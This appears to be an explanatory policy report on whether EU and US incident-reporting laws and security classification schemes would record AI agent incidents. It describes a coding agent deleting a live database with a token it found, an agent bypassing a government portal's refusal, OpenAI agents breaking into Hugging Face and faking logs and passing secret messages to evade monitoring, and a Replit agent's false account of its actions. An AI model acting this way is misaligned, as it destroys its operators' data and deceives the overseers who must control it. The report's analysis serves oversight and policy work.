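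At 4 pm on a Friday, the company's coding agent deletes a storage volume in the live system while fixing an unrelated error. The company recovers everything by 4 pm on Monday. In one version, the volume held all the bookings. In another, it held only those of 45 rental firms, whose staff have 855 accounts. Counting both the firms and the accounts, that makes 900 users, or 4.5% of users. The last column has the same loss for the same 45 firms, but the company suspects an intruder.

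| Criterion | Agent deletes all bookings | Agent deletes 45 firms' bookings | Suspected intruder deletes 45 firms' bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss above €500,000 | Yes (€700,000) | No (€150,000) | No (€150,000) |
| Service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes | Yes (72 hours) | No | No |
| Service limited for more than 1,000 users for over an hour | Yes (20,000) | No (900) | No (900) |
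| Data compromised for more than 1,000 users | Yes (20,000) | No (900) | No (900) |
| Data compromised by suspected malicious action, any number of users | No | No | Yes |
| Report due under NIS2? | Yes | No | Yes |

The agent's total deletion easily exceeds every limit that does not depend on malice. The European Commission counts a complete outage as lasting until the service returns to its earlier level, so loading an old backup on Saturday, as PocketOS did, would not end it. Refunds, overtime, outside specialists and lost revenue all count towards the loss, but fines and later security upgrades do not.

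The two smaller deletions cause the same harm, but the company has to report only the one it blames on an intruder. It may not know at first whether an intruder or its own agent was responsible, and suspicion of an intruder is enough to require a report. The 24-hour period starts when the company is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. If it identifies its own agent as the cause before then, it may have nothing to report, so the speed of the investigation matters, as it does under the US rule.

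The loss criterion makes smaller accidents harder to ignore because it includes losses that an incident "is capable of causing". A company that did not yet know whether it could recover its data, as PocketOS at first did not, would have to estimate the cost of a permanent loss and report the incident if the estimate exceeded €500,000.

Repeated accidents can also count together as one significant incident. If the company leaves the same unrestricted token in place, the agent might use it four months later to delete another volume, at a cost of €400,000. The two deletions would then count as one significant incident, because they have the same apparent root cause, happened within six months and together cost €550,000. This rule is especially relevant to agents, since an agent with the same access can easily repeat a mistake.

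The maintenance exclusion is also narrower than the US one for good-faith mistakes. It covers scheduled interruptions and the "planned consequences" of scheduled maintenance. If an agent deletes the wrong volume during planned maintenance, that consequence is unplanned, so the company cannot rely on the exclusion, whether or not somebody had asked for the work.

The GDPR covers part of what NIS2 misses, because the bookings contain drivers' names and contact details. The software company holds this data on behalf of the 45 rental firms, so it must tell the firms about the loss without undue delay. Each firm must then decide whether the loss puts its drivers at risk. The authorities might receive 45 notices about one deletion, or none if every firm concludes that a weekend without bookings was only an inconvenience. If the volume had held only the cars' service histories, the GDPR would not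 have required any notice.

### The eggs and the Medicare portal

None of the four laws would record the unwanted eggs. DORA's separate definition of a payment-related incident covers events "whether ICT-related or not" (ICT is information and communications technology), but the event must harm payment data or payment services, and the card payment went through correctly. A single grocery order would also be far too small to be a major incident.

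The Medicare access fits NIS2's definition of an incident well, because it compromised confidentiality and the agent's reasons make no difference. NIS2 also covers central government bodies, so the same access to a European department's portal would be an incident. It probably would not be a significant one, because the agent disrupted nothing and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen personal data. The GDPR would not apply, because there was no sign that personal data had been seen. The department could still report the access voluntarily, since NIS2 allows organisations to notify minor incidents and near misses. Voluntary reporting would also cover the agent's failed attempt to get data from the health institute.

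The numerical criteria do not apply to government departments. If a cloud host had found the same traces in its own logs, it could have suspected a malicious intruder and would then have had to report, even though little data was involved. An email from OpenAI explaining that a research agent had left the traces would have removed much of that suspicion, and perhaps also the duty to report.

Under the implementing regulation, a digital provider that receives a tip from outside must assess it in a timely manner, but the time limit for reporting starts only after that first assessment. Services Australia took four days over that step. OpenAI would have had no more duty to report the visit under NIS2 than under the US rules, because its own data and services were unharmed.

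### What the form records, and who reads it

A definition that covers an agent's mistake helps statisticians only if the report identifies the agent. The most detailed evidence on whether reports do so is DORA's 76-field form, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) prescribes for all financial firms.

Suppose a bank's AI agent deletes customer accounts and the incident is major. In the final report, the bank must choose from five root causes: malicious actions, process failure, system failure or malfunction, human error, and external event. None of them specifically covers AI agents. "Human error" is wrong if the agent chose the deletion. The options under "system failure" cover hardware, incompatible or badly configured software, slow software and network settings, but an agent that sends a valid deletion command may be working at full speed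 on a healthy network. "Process failure" fits better, since its options include poor identity and access management, poor change management and failed backups. These options describe the conditions that let the deletion through, but not the decision to delete.

The bank may tick several causes, and for most of them it can choose "other" and explain. It must also describe in its own words the sequence of events that led to the incident, so it can say that an agent caused it. To count such incidents, a supervisor would have to read these descriptions, because one bank might file a deletion under process failure and another under human error.

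The choice of incident type causes a similar problem. A bank that calls the deletion "cybersecurity-related" must then select the techniques of the "threat actor" from a list that includes "data destruction", even though there was no attacker.

The forms for the other laws are less settled. Member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, agreed common templates for NIS2 reports on 26 May 2026, and the Commission plans to make them mandatory, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that it was not yet publicly known how much detail the templates would require. An earlier ENISA reporting guideline has a field for root cause category, and one of the options is system failure or malfunction.

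The GDPR requires a description of the breach, its likely consequences and the organisation's response, but it does not expressly require the cause. The EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026), which was open for comment until 5 August, is meant to gather everything the law requires, according to Matheson's *EDPB adopt draft data breach notification template* (2026). Ropes & Gray add that it goes further than the legal minimum and that national authorities are free not to use it. A field for automated actions could therefore exist in some countries and not in others.

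The agent's developer may never see any of these reports. Under NIS2 they go to a national cyber response team or authority. Under DORA, Hannes Snellman's *ICT-related incident management, classification and reporting* shows that they go to the financial supervisor. In Germany that is BaFin, which forwards them to the central bank, according to the Bundesbank's *Digital operational resilience Act (DORA)*. DORA's form has a field for naming an outside provider if the incident originated there, so a bank could name the company that sold it the agent. But the bank has no duty under the reporting rules to send that company a copy. Duties to inform others are mostly owed to customers and the people whose data are involved.

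Under the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, the developer must report an incident, but only once it knows of it, and the Act does not oblige customers to tell it. Cursor could learn of a deletion from a support request or a social media post, or not at all. Manufacturers must also pass on vulnerabilities they find in components made by others, so Cursor might have to tell Anthropic about a model's tendency to take dangerous actions. That would depend on whether a model reached over the internet counts as a component and whether such a tendency counts as a vulnerability.

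Other countries may also receive reports late. The national team that receives a manufacturer's report normally shares it with its counterparts through a common platform. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions for delaying that sharing. A team may delay because of the nature of the information, because a counterpart cannot keep it confidential, or because the platform is compromised or out of service.

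### One European portal or many national ones

In 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. ENISA would run the portal, and companies would use it to report under several laws (Alston & Bird, 2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing lists six: the four discussed here, a directive on the resilience of critical organisations, and the eIDAS rules on electronic identification. The EU's AI Act is not among them, and DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, asked in February for it to be added.

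The main argument for a portal is that it would reduce repeated paperwork. Ropes & Gray point out that a company with no main base in the EU may have to report one data breach to the authority in every affected country, and in Germany to as many as sixteen state authorities. NIS2 has no equivalent of the GDPR rule that lets a company based in the EU report to one lead authority.

A portal would do little to get agents' mistakes reported. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the portal would leave NIS2's triggers, content requirements and deadlines unchanged. ENISA would check the format of each report and forward it to the right national body. The company with 45 affected customers would still have nothing to report under NIS2, and a supervisor would still receive a form with no option for agents.

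Several governments opposed the plan anyway. Pisonero Hernández reports in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* that they considered the system too complex and feared that a single portal could put information systems and national security at risk. CENTR, the association of Europe's national domain registries, argued that the portal would help only a limited number of companies, mostly ones established outside the EU, because a European company is typically supervised by only one country.

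The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position would replace the EU portal with one national entry point in each member state and an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article in the German press, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the European Parliament is expected to agree its own in February. The two sides must then negotiate, so the existing channels will remain in place into 2027.

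For incidents without an attacker, the same text's changes to breach notification matter more than the portal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the Council would require companies to notify a data breach only if it is likely to cause a high risk to people, and would allow them 96 hours instead of 72. The extra day would help a company find out whether an agent or an intruder was responsible. The higher threshold would exclude many accidents, because people are seldom at high risk when an agent deletes data that the company later recovers. The 45 rental firms would probably have nothing to notify, and their software supplier already has no duty to report under NIS2.

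## Can the classification schemes security teams use record the event?

Companies and security firms also record many incidents that no law requires them to report, using shared classification schemes so that researchers can compare cases across teams. VERIS, the scheme behind Verizon's breach reports, covers harm without an attacker and can record the PocketOS deletion. But it has no category for an AI agent, so the record would look like an employee's mistake. Other widely used schemes list product flaws, kinds of risk or methods of attack. NIST has proposed a category that includes an AI system's own malfunctions, but plans to concentrate on harm to national security and public safety.

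### Coding the PocketOS deletion in VERIS

The American telecoms company Verizon uses the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS) for a yearly study of security incidents. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents supplied by nearly a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and cyber insurers. For each incident, an analyst enters the actor who caused it, the action that actor took, the asset affected and the attribute damaged. An incident is any security event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset. It becomes a breach if data is confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorised party.

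Neither definition requires an attacker. Thompson (2014) explains in *Threat Actors* that an actor may cause an incident without malice or even without meaning to. Verizon's example is an employee who leaves sensitive documents in a seat pocket. One of the seven categories of action, error, is meant for mistakes.

Two of the four entries for PocketOS are easy to fill in. The asset is a server, and the attribute is availability, which Verizon defines to include deletion and interruption. Nobody outside the company saw the data, so the deletion is an incident and not a breach.

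The action is harder to choose. VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines error as anything done "incorrectly or inadvertently" and includes malfunctions, but it excludes a deliberate step that later proves unwise. The agent's action deserves the error label, although deliberately deleting a volume to fix a credential mismatch sounds like an unwise decision. The agent was working on the test environment, and there's no sign that it was trying to delete live data. Its action is close to that of an engineer who deletes the live volume believing it is the test copy, which most analysts would call an error.

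The event also fits the VERIS category of misuse, which covers using entrusted resources or privileges for anything other than their intended purpose, with or without malice. The agent used a token meant for managing web addresses to delete storage. VERIS reserves misuse for parties the organisation trusts, and PocketOS had trusted the agent with its files. Hacking is a poor fit because it involves getting around a security mechanism, and Railway's systems accepted the token as valid. An incident in VERIS can have several actions, so an analyst could reasonably enter both error and misuse.

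The actor is the hardest part of the event to record. Every record needs one, which the analyst classifies as external, internal or partner, or as "unknown" if they can't tell. Internal actors are employees, contractors, interns and other staff. Partners are other businesses, such as suppliers and hosting providers. External actors range from criminal groups to the weather. The agent is a program, so the analyst has to attribute its action to somebody else or treat it as if it were a person.

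| Who the analyst holds responsible | Actor | Action | How the record would read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at PocketOS who was running the agent | Internal | Error | An employee deleted the wrong data |
| The agent, treated as a member of staff | Internal | Error and misuse | An insider used a credential for the wrong purpose and deleted the wrong data |
| Cursor's maker, which supplied the agent | Partner | Error | A supplier made a mistake |
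| Nobody in particular | Unknown | Error | Somebody made a mistake |

The first row is the most natural reading. The third is weak, because Verizon counts a partner as the actor only if the partner initiated the incident, and nobody at Cursor did anything that Friday afternoon to start this one. An AI agent would appear in any of the four records only if the analyst added it in the notes. A researcher looking for agents' mistakes would have to read those notes, just as a European supervisor would have to read the free-text part of a bank's report.

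Another rule affects whoever left the token in a file. According to Thompson, a person who only contributed to a breach through an error is not an actor if somebody else carried it out. If an analyst applied this rule here and treated the agent as the actor, the record would omit the careless handling of the token. If the agent is not an actor, the careless person may be the only actor the analyst can name.

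As of August 2026, the planned changes on the front page of VERIS's public repository did not include AI agents as a new kind of actor. The main idea for version 2.0 is to record the order of events, which would help with PocketOS because the record could show that the agent found the token before it deleted the volume. The lists of permitted values change more often than the scheme itself, so the maintainers could also add a value for agents without releasing a new version.

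Verizon's 2026 report discusses AI as a tool for attackers. It analyses 793 malicious users of Anthropic's models, who typically sought help with about 15 attack techniques each. Its definitions mention chatbots only in a joking note, "No AI chatbots allowed", on the category "Person", which covers people who become targets.

Better categories alone would not make agents' deletions visible in Verizon's statistics. In the 2024 edition, 2,671 of the 2,679 incidents in the error group involved confirmed disclosure of data, according to Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors*. That leaves eight for all other mistakes, including deletions. By contrast, data loss was the most common result among the harmful agent incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. The difference probably has much to do with who contributes cases. A company that restores its own database may never call a forensics firm, an insurer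 or the police, whereas privacy laws force many companies to disclose leaks. The PocketOS deletion also came too late for the 2026 edition, which covers incidents up to 31 October 2025.

The unwanted eggs damaged no information asset, so there is nothing to record in VERIS. Services Australia could enter the Medicare access as hacking by an external actor, because the agent got around the portal's refusal. It would also count as a breach, since the agent read non-public files. The entry would put OpenAI in the same broad category as criminal groups and foreign governments, though a more specific field could distinguish them. OpenAI would again have no incident of its own to enter.

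### A CVE identifier needs a flaw

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a catalogue number for a known weakness in software or hardware. It lets a vendor's warning, a scanning tool and a customer's list of pending updates refer to the same weakness. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, describes such a weakness as one that somebody can exploit in an attack. The attack has to be possible, but it doesn't have to have happened.

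In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak data. This weakness has an identifier, CVE-2025-32711, but Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to any customer. The PocketOS deletion did harm customers, but it's much harder to say which flaw an identifier would describe.

A vulnerability is easiest to imagine in Cursor. If the editor had skipped a confirmation step that the user had switched on, that would have been a defect in a particular version, which an attacker could exploit and an update could fix. The Cursor bug of December 2025 was somewhat like this, but Crane did not cite it as the cause of his loss.

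Railway's design is another candidate, because it had broad tokens and required no confirmation from programs. Someone who stole such a token could have done the same damage, so a researcher might reasonably have reported the design as a weakness. The identifier would then describe the token and the missing confirmation, but not the agent's decision.

The model's decision has the weakest claim to a CVE identifier. No faulty line of code accounts for it, and the same model may decide differently the next time. Security teams sort CVEs by the type of underlying error, such as reading past the end of a block of memory, and a bad decision has no obvious place in such a list. Customers also can't install an update that rules out bad decisions. An identifier for Claude Opus 4.6 might even point customers to the wrong remedy, because in the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the situation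 explained far more of the harm than the choice of model did.

The fault may also lie in a combination of parts. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the components of an agent system can each perform as expected and still cause an incident through their interaction. The PocketOS deletion required a model that attempted it, an editor that allowed it, a token in the wrong file and a host that didn't ask for confirmation. Removing any one of these might have prevented the loss, so a catalogue of flaws in individual products is poorly suited to describing the event.

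It is unclear whether any deletion without an attacker has ever received a CVE identifier or a formal security advisory. In the known responses, Railway and Replit instead made deleted data easier to recover. These changes help each company's own customers, but no scanning tool would alert the customers of another host with the same design.

### Lists of risks and attack techniques

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists risks for developers to guard against, including tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and rogue agents. OWASP also has a scoring system for agent risks, with entries for insecure interaction with critical systems and for agents whose actions are hard to trace.

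Risk categories can be used to label past events, as Kumar and colleagues did in their registry. They gave at least one OWASP code to each of the 451 records that fell within the scope of the OWASP list, which covers software agents. The list is therefore broad enough to include the PocketOS deletion, which would probably be classed as abuse of privileges.

But the code would be the same if an attacker had hijacked the agent and made it use the token. Only the registry's separate field for how an event was discovered shows that no attacker was involved. Kumar and colleagues don't use the OWASP codes to estimate how common each risk is, because the categories overlap and fixed rules assigned some of the codes.

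MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the October 2025 version, which added a level of evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" only if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. An agent that caused the same damage without an attacker would therefore not make a technique "realized".

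Zenity (2026), a security company that contributes to ATLAS, describes one of the newer entries, a technique in which attackers use an agent to collect passwords and keys from the tools it connects to. The PocketOS agent also picked up a key that nobody had given it for the job, but the technique does not apply because there was no attacker.

ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer systems, has the same limit. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS methodology* describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics. The maintainers of VERIS had to write extra techniques for the actions that ATT&CK lacks in order to connect the two.

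The focus on attackers also affects what companies test. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. An attacker triggers the harm in every InjecAgent case, while the registry includes 92 failures that involved no attacker. InjecAgent also covers only three of the registry's 12 kinds of exposed system, or "surfaces". A company that relied on InjecAgent would learn whether its agent obeys a malicious instruction in an email, but very little about whether the agent might delete the wrong database by itself.

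### NIST's two categories

On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on responding to AI incidents. The government's AI Action Plan had asked NIST to work with industry to bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. In their slides, Raunak and Cihon put attacks in a category called "AI Under Attack" and put misuse and malfunction in another called "AI-Induced Incidents".

For attacks, the slides use a definition from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with private companies. The definition repeats the harm part of the federal one, including the words "without lawful authority", but applies it to AI. It covers danger to the AI system itself, to other systems it has enabled or created, and to the information they hold.

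NIST uses this definition for attacks, but its wording doesn't mention an attacker, so it could in principle cover an agent's mistake. Oddly, whether it does depends on whether AI enabled or created the damaged system. PocketOS's booking database was part of ordinary software that car rental firms used and that could run without AI, so it probably wouldn't qualify. The database that Replit's agent wiped might qualify, because the agent had built Jason Lemkin's application. In both cases, somebody would still have to decide whether an agent with valid credentials had lawful authority.

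The working definition of an AI-induced incident fits better because it covers any incident in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. Its examples of malfunction include invented facts, flattery that encourages a user's delusions, reward hacking (where a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what its makers wanted) and operational failures in critical infrastructure. The PocketOS agent's deletion of a volume would count as a malfunction on most readings, and even if it did not, the harm came from the use of an AI system.

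The slides describe the second category as harm "aside from compromise of security properties", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers the PocketOS deletion. The deletion compromised the security properties of the database, not those of the AI system. It belongs in the second category if the phrase refers only to the AI system, but could fall outside both categories if the phrase refers to any system. The first reading is more likely, because the slides define the attack category by the security properties of AI.

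NIST planned a separate workstream for each category. One would update existing cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, and the other would recommend how to respond to misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm "particularly to national security and public safety". The PocketOS incident fits that focus poorly, because the lost bookings put nobody in danger and stopped no public service. The word "particularly" leaves room for smaller events, and the slides offer the focus only as one way to narrow the harms. Even so, guidance written with bioweapons and infrastructure failures in mind may be of little use to a small software company with a missing database.

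The same deletion at a hospital or an electricity company would fit easily. The Medicare access also fits better than the PocketOS case because the agent entered a government health portal, though there is no sign that it saw patient records. An unwanted purchase of a dozen eggs would meet the working definition if a small financial loss counts as harm, but the focus on security and safety would exclude it.

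The slides also leave open whether AI incidents differ enough from ordinary ones to need guidance of their own. PocketOS would have had to revoke the token, restore the data and notify its customers no matter who or what had deleted the volume. The cause matters more afterwards, when the company decides whether to look for an intruder or restrict its agent.

The voluntary guidance that NIST published with the NSA and CISA in October 2026 puts an agent's own choices in a separate category, the "SI control incident". The May slides had grouped them with misuse. The PocketOS deletion could qualify as an SI control incident if the agent broke a limit the company had set and the loss was significant.

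### A report form for attacked agents

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a detailed list of what a report about an agent should contain, but they limited it to incidents in which someone compromised the agent's security.

They give two main reasons. First, security reporting assumes that an attacker exploits a weakness and that the system's operator is the victim, so a useful report needs information about the attacker. Safety reporting starts from harm, usually after a model has failed, and aims to protect outsiders from the AI system. Second, work on safety had already begun. Ezell and colleagues had proposed a way to analyse agent incidents unrelated to security, while attacks on agents had no reporting standard.

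The events in this report have features of both security and safety incidents. At PocketOS the operator was a victim, as in a security incident, but there was no attacker. Services Australia was an outsider harmed by an AI system, as in a safety incident, but it found a break-in on its server. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They mention the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that got into other organisations' systems, and say their way of describing an agent could also be used when the AI caused the incident.

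It could serve for PocketOS as well. The table applies some of their fields to the deletion.

| Field | What a report on PocketOS would contain |
|---|---|
| Autonomy allowed by design | Which actions the editor's settings let the agent take without asking |
| Autonomy used in the incident | The agent deleted a volume without asking anyone |
| Data read | The unrelated file that held the token |
| Authentication tokens | A token created for web addresses that covered the whole Railway account |
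| Tools used | One request to Railway to delete a volume, with the volume's identifier |
| Delegation chain | Who gave the agent its task, and whether another agent passed it on |
| Reasoning | What the model wrote before it sent the request |

None of these fields depends on an attacker. If all of them were filled in, an investigator would have a good chance of telling apart the four explanations for the ticket company's missing table. Pustozerova and colleagues also want a report to distinguish between a tool malfunction, the wrong choice of tool, the wrong input to a tool and the wrong order of steps. The PocketOS agent made the wrong choice when it used deletion as the remedy, and gave the wrong input when it sent the identifier of the live volume. VERIS would probably record both mistakes as a single error.

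The record has to come from a source other than the agent's own account. Pustozerova and colleagues worry that a compromised agent could alter its logs to hide an attack, and they recommend storing logs where any change would be detected. An agent can also mislead its user when there is no attacker, as the Replit agent's false account did. Railway's log of the deletion request would be better evidence than anything the PocketOS agent wrote afterwards.

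Detailed records can also expose personal data and trade secrets, so Pustozerova and colleagues separate what a company should keep from what it should disclose. They recommend that standard reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough to contain many incidents each, and they give VERIS as a model. Following this advice now would protect privacy but hide agents' mistakes, because free text is currently the main place in VERIS, and on the EU's form for banks, to write that an AI agent deleted the data. A yes-or-no field for whether an AI agent took the harmful action could record this instead without identifying anyone, whereas a category as narrow as agents that delete car rental bookings would identify PocketOS.

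## Do AI safety laws require a report?

AI safety laws seldom require a report. An incident under these laws need not involve an attack, so an agent's own mistake can in principle count. But the laws in force in California and the EU mostly concern deaths, injuries and enormous losses, and they require reports from companies that build the most powerful models or sell AI for sensitive uses. None of them clearly required a report about the PocketOS deletion, the unwanted eggs or the Medicare access. California officials concluded that their law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI has since asked for a broader law.

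### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) places the duty to report on a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only the largest AI projects reach that amount. A company that uses such a model but has not trained one has no duty to report under the act.

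A "critical safety incident" is any one of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

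A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

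A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. An agent's own action is easy to report this way because the developer doesn't have to identify an attacker or a motive.

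The affected party can report too. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal that takes confidential reports from developers and members of the public. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. From 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them.

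### The Hugging Face break-in, limb by limb

In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, a September article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) reported that state officials did not consider the break-in reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold".

The first and third limbs are not met because both require death or bodily injury, and neither occurred. This holds even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of the agents, and whether or not the agents reached any model weights.

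The incident fails the second limb only because the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful oversight when they broke into another company's servers without human direction, and they also evaded their developer's control. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer data sets, all apparently connected to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

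Snow's conclusion is open to question on the fourth limb, the only one that requires no harm. Mission Local, drawing on METR's investigation, writes that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. SB 53 does exclude some evaluations, but only from the fourth limb, and only if they were designed to elicit the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, explaining the gap by saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. It could reply that a test of hacking naturally invites attempts to get around controls, but faking logs was not part of the exercise.

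The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which suggests that it did. But the agents were trying to do well on a test and caused little harm. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings about the agents' conduct, but Cal OES did not change its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

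The lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November fits this reading of SB 53. It relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these figures, and they do not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

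If the figures are right, an investigation revealed more than 50 incidents that the public had not heard about. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Bonta accused the company of failing to give detailed information about dozens of them.

SB 53 has two other channels that don't require harm to have occurred. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that their employer's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An escape from a test environment could be reported through either channel, but the summaries are not records of events, and an employee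 must decide to speak up.

### Proposals to widen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI published a request to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger security throughout development, to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

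This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in. It would probably also cover the Medicare access, because the agent got past the portal's refusal and read files that were not public. Because the definition includes the word "could", it might even cover failed attempts, such as the one at Australia's health institute. It would not cover the egg incident or PocketOS, where the agent destroyed its own operator's data but compromised nobody's secrets. In effect, OpenAI has proposed a definition that fits its own embarrassing incidents of the summer but leaves out data loss in ordinary use. Monitoring is also a separate duty from reporting, so a developer that monitors its models well still needs a rule about whom to tell.

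OpenAI did change its position, but by less than Constantin's headline implies. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that the company's August 2025 letter to Newsom complained about fragmented state regulation but never mentioned SB 53. The bill its leaders clearly opposed was SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

In July, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, that he had worked hard to produce a bill the governor would sign, and that the work wasn't finished. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in because it had several possible triggers. His claim is plausible, though he was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. SB 1047 would have required reports of events that demonstrably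 increased the risk of a critical harm, including a serious failure of a developer's technical controls. But the developer would still have had to accept that a break-in for test answers increased that risk.

Newsom's office defended the narrower law by saying that its drafters had designed it to be updated as threats change. In November the state published recommendations for updating it. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting, state safety standards and the power to order an emergency shutdown. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel behind the recommendations would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January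 Action* (2026) reports that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly when he takes office in January.

A shorter deadline doesn't affect events below the reporting threshold. For the Medicare access, both parts of the proposal would have mattered. OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August. If the access had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 27 August under the present deadline, or by 14 August under the proposed one. Services Australia received OpenAI's email on 10 September. But the report would have gone to Cal OES in Sacramento, which SB 53 allows to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The list doesn't include foreign governments or the affected party.

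California may also be able to widen reporting without a new law. Cal OES can designate a federal law or guidance document that is meant to address catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least as strict as SB 53's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and breaking it becomes a violation of SB 53. In principle, this could give some legal force to voluntary guidance such as the October document on control incidents, but few developers would choose a standard that made them report more.

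### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a broader reporting trigger. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that the bill, as it stood in September 2025, would have required developers to report certain events if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model, and a loss of human control. A spokesman for the bill's Senate author said that reportable events could include ones that hadn't yet led to harm.

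The Hugging Face break-in fits that wording well. The PocketOS incident fits half of it, because the agent acted without its user's request. But a deleted booking database is weak evidence that a model is more likely to cause critical harm, which in the bill meant roughly mass death or a billion dollars of damage.

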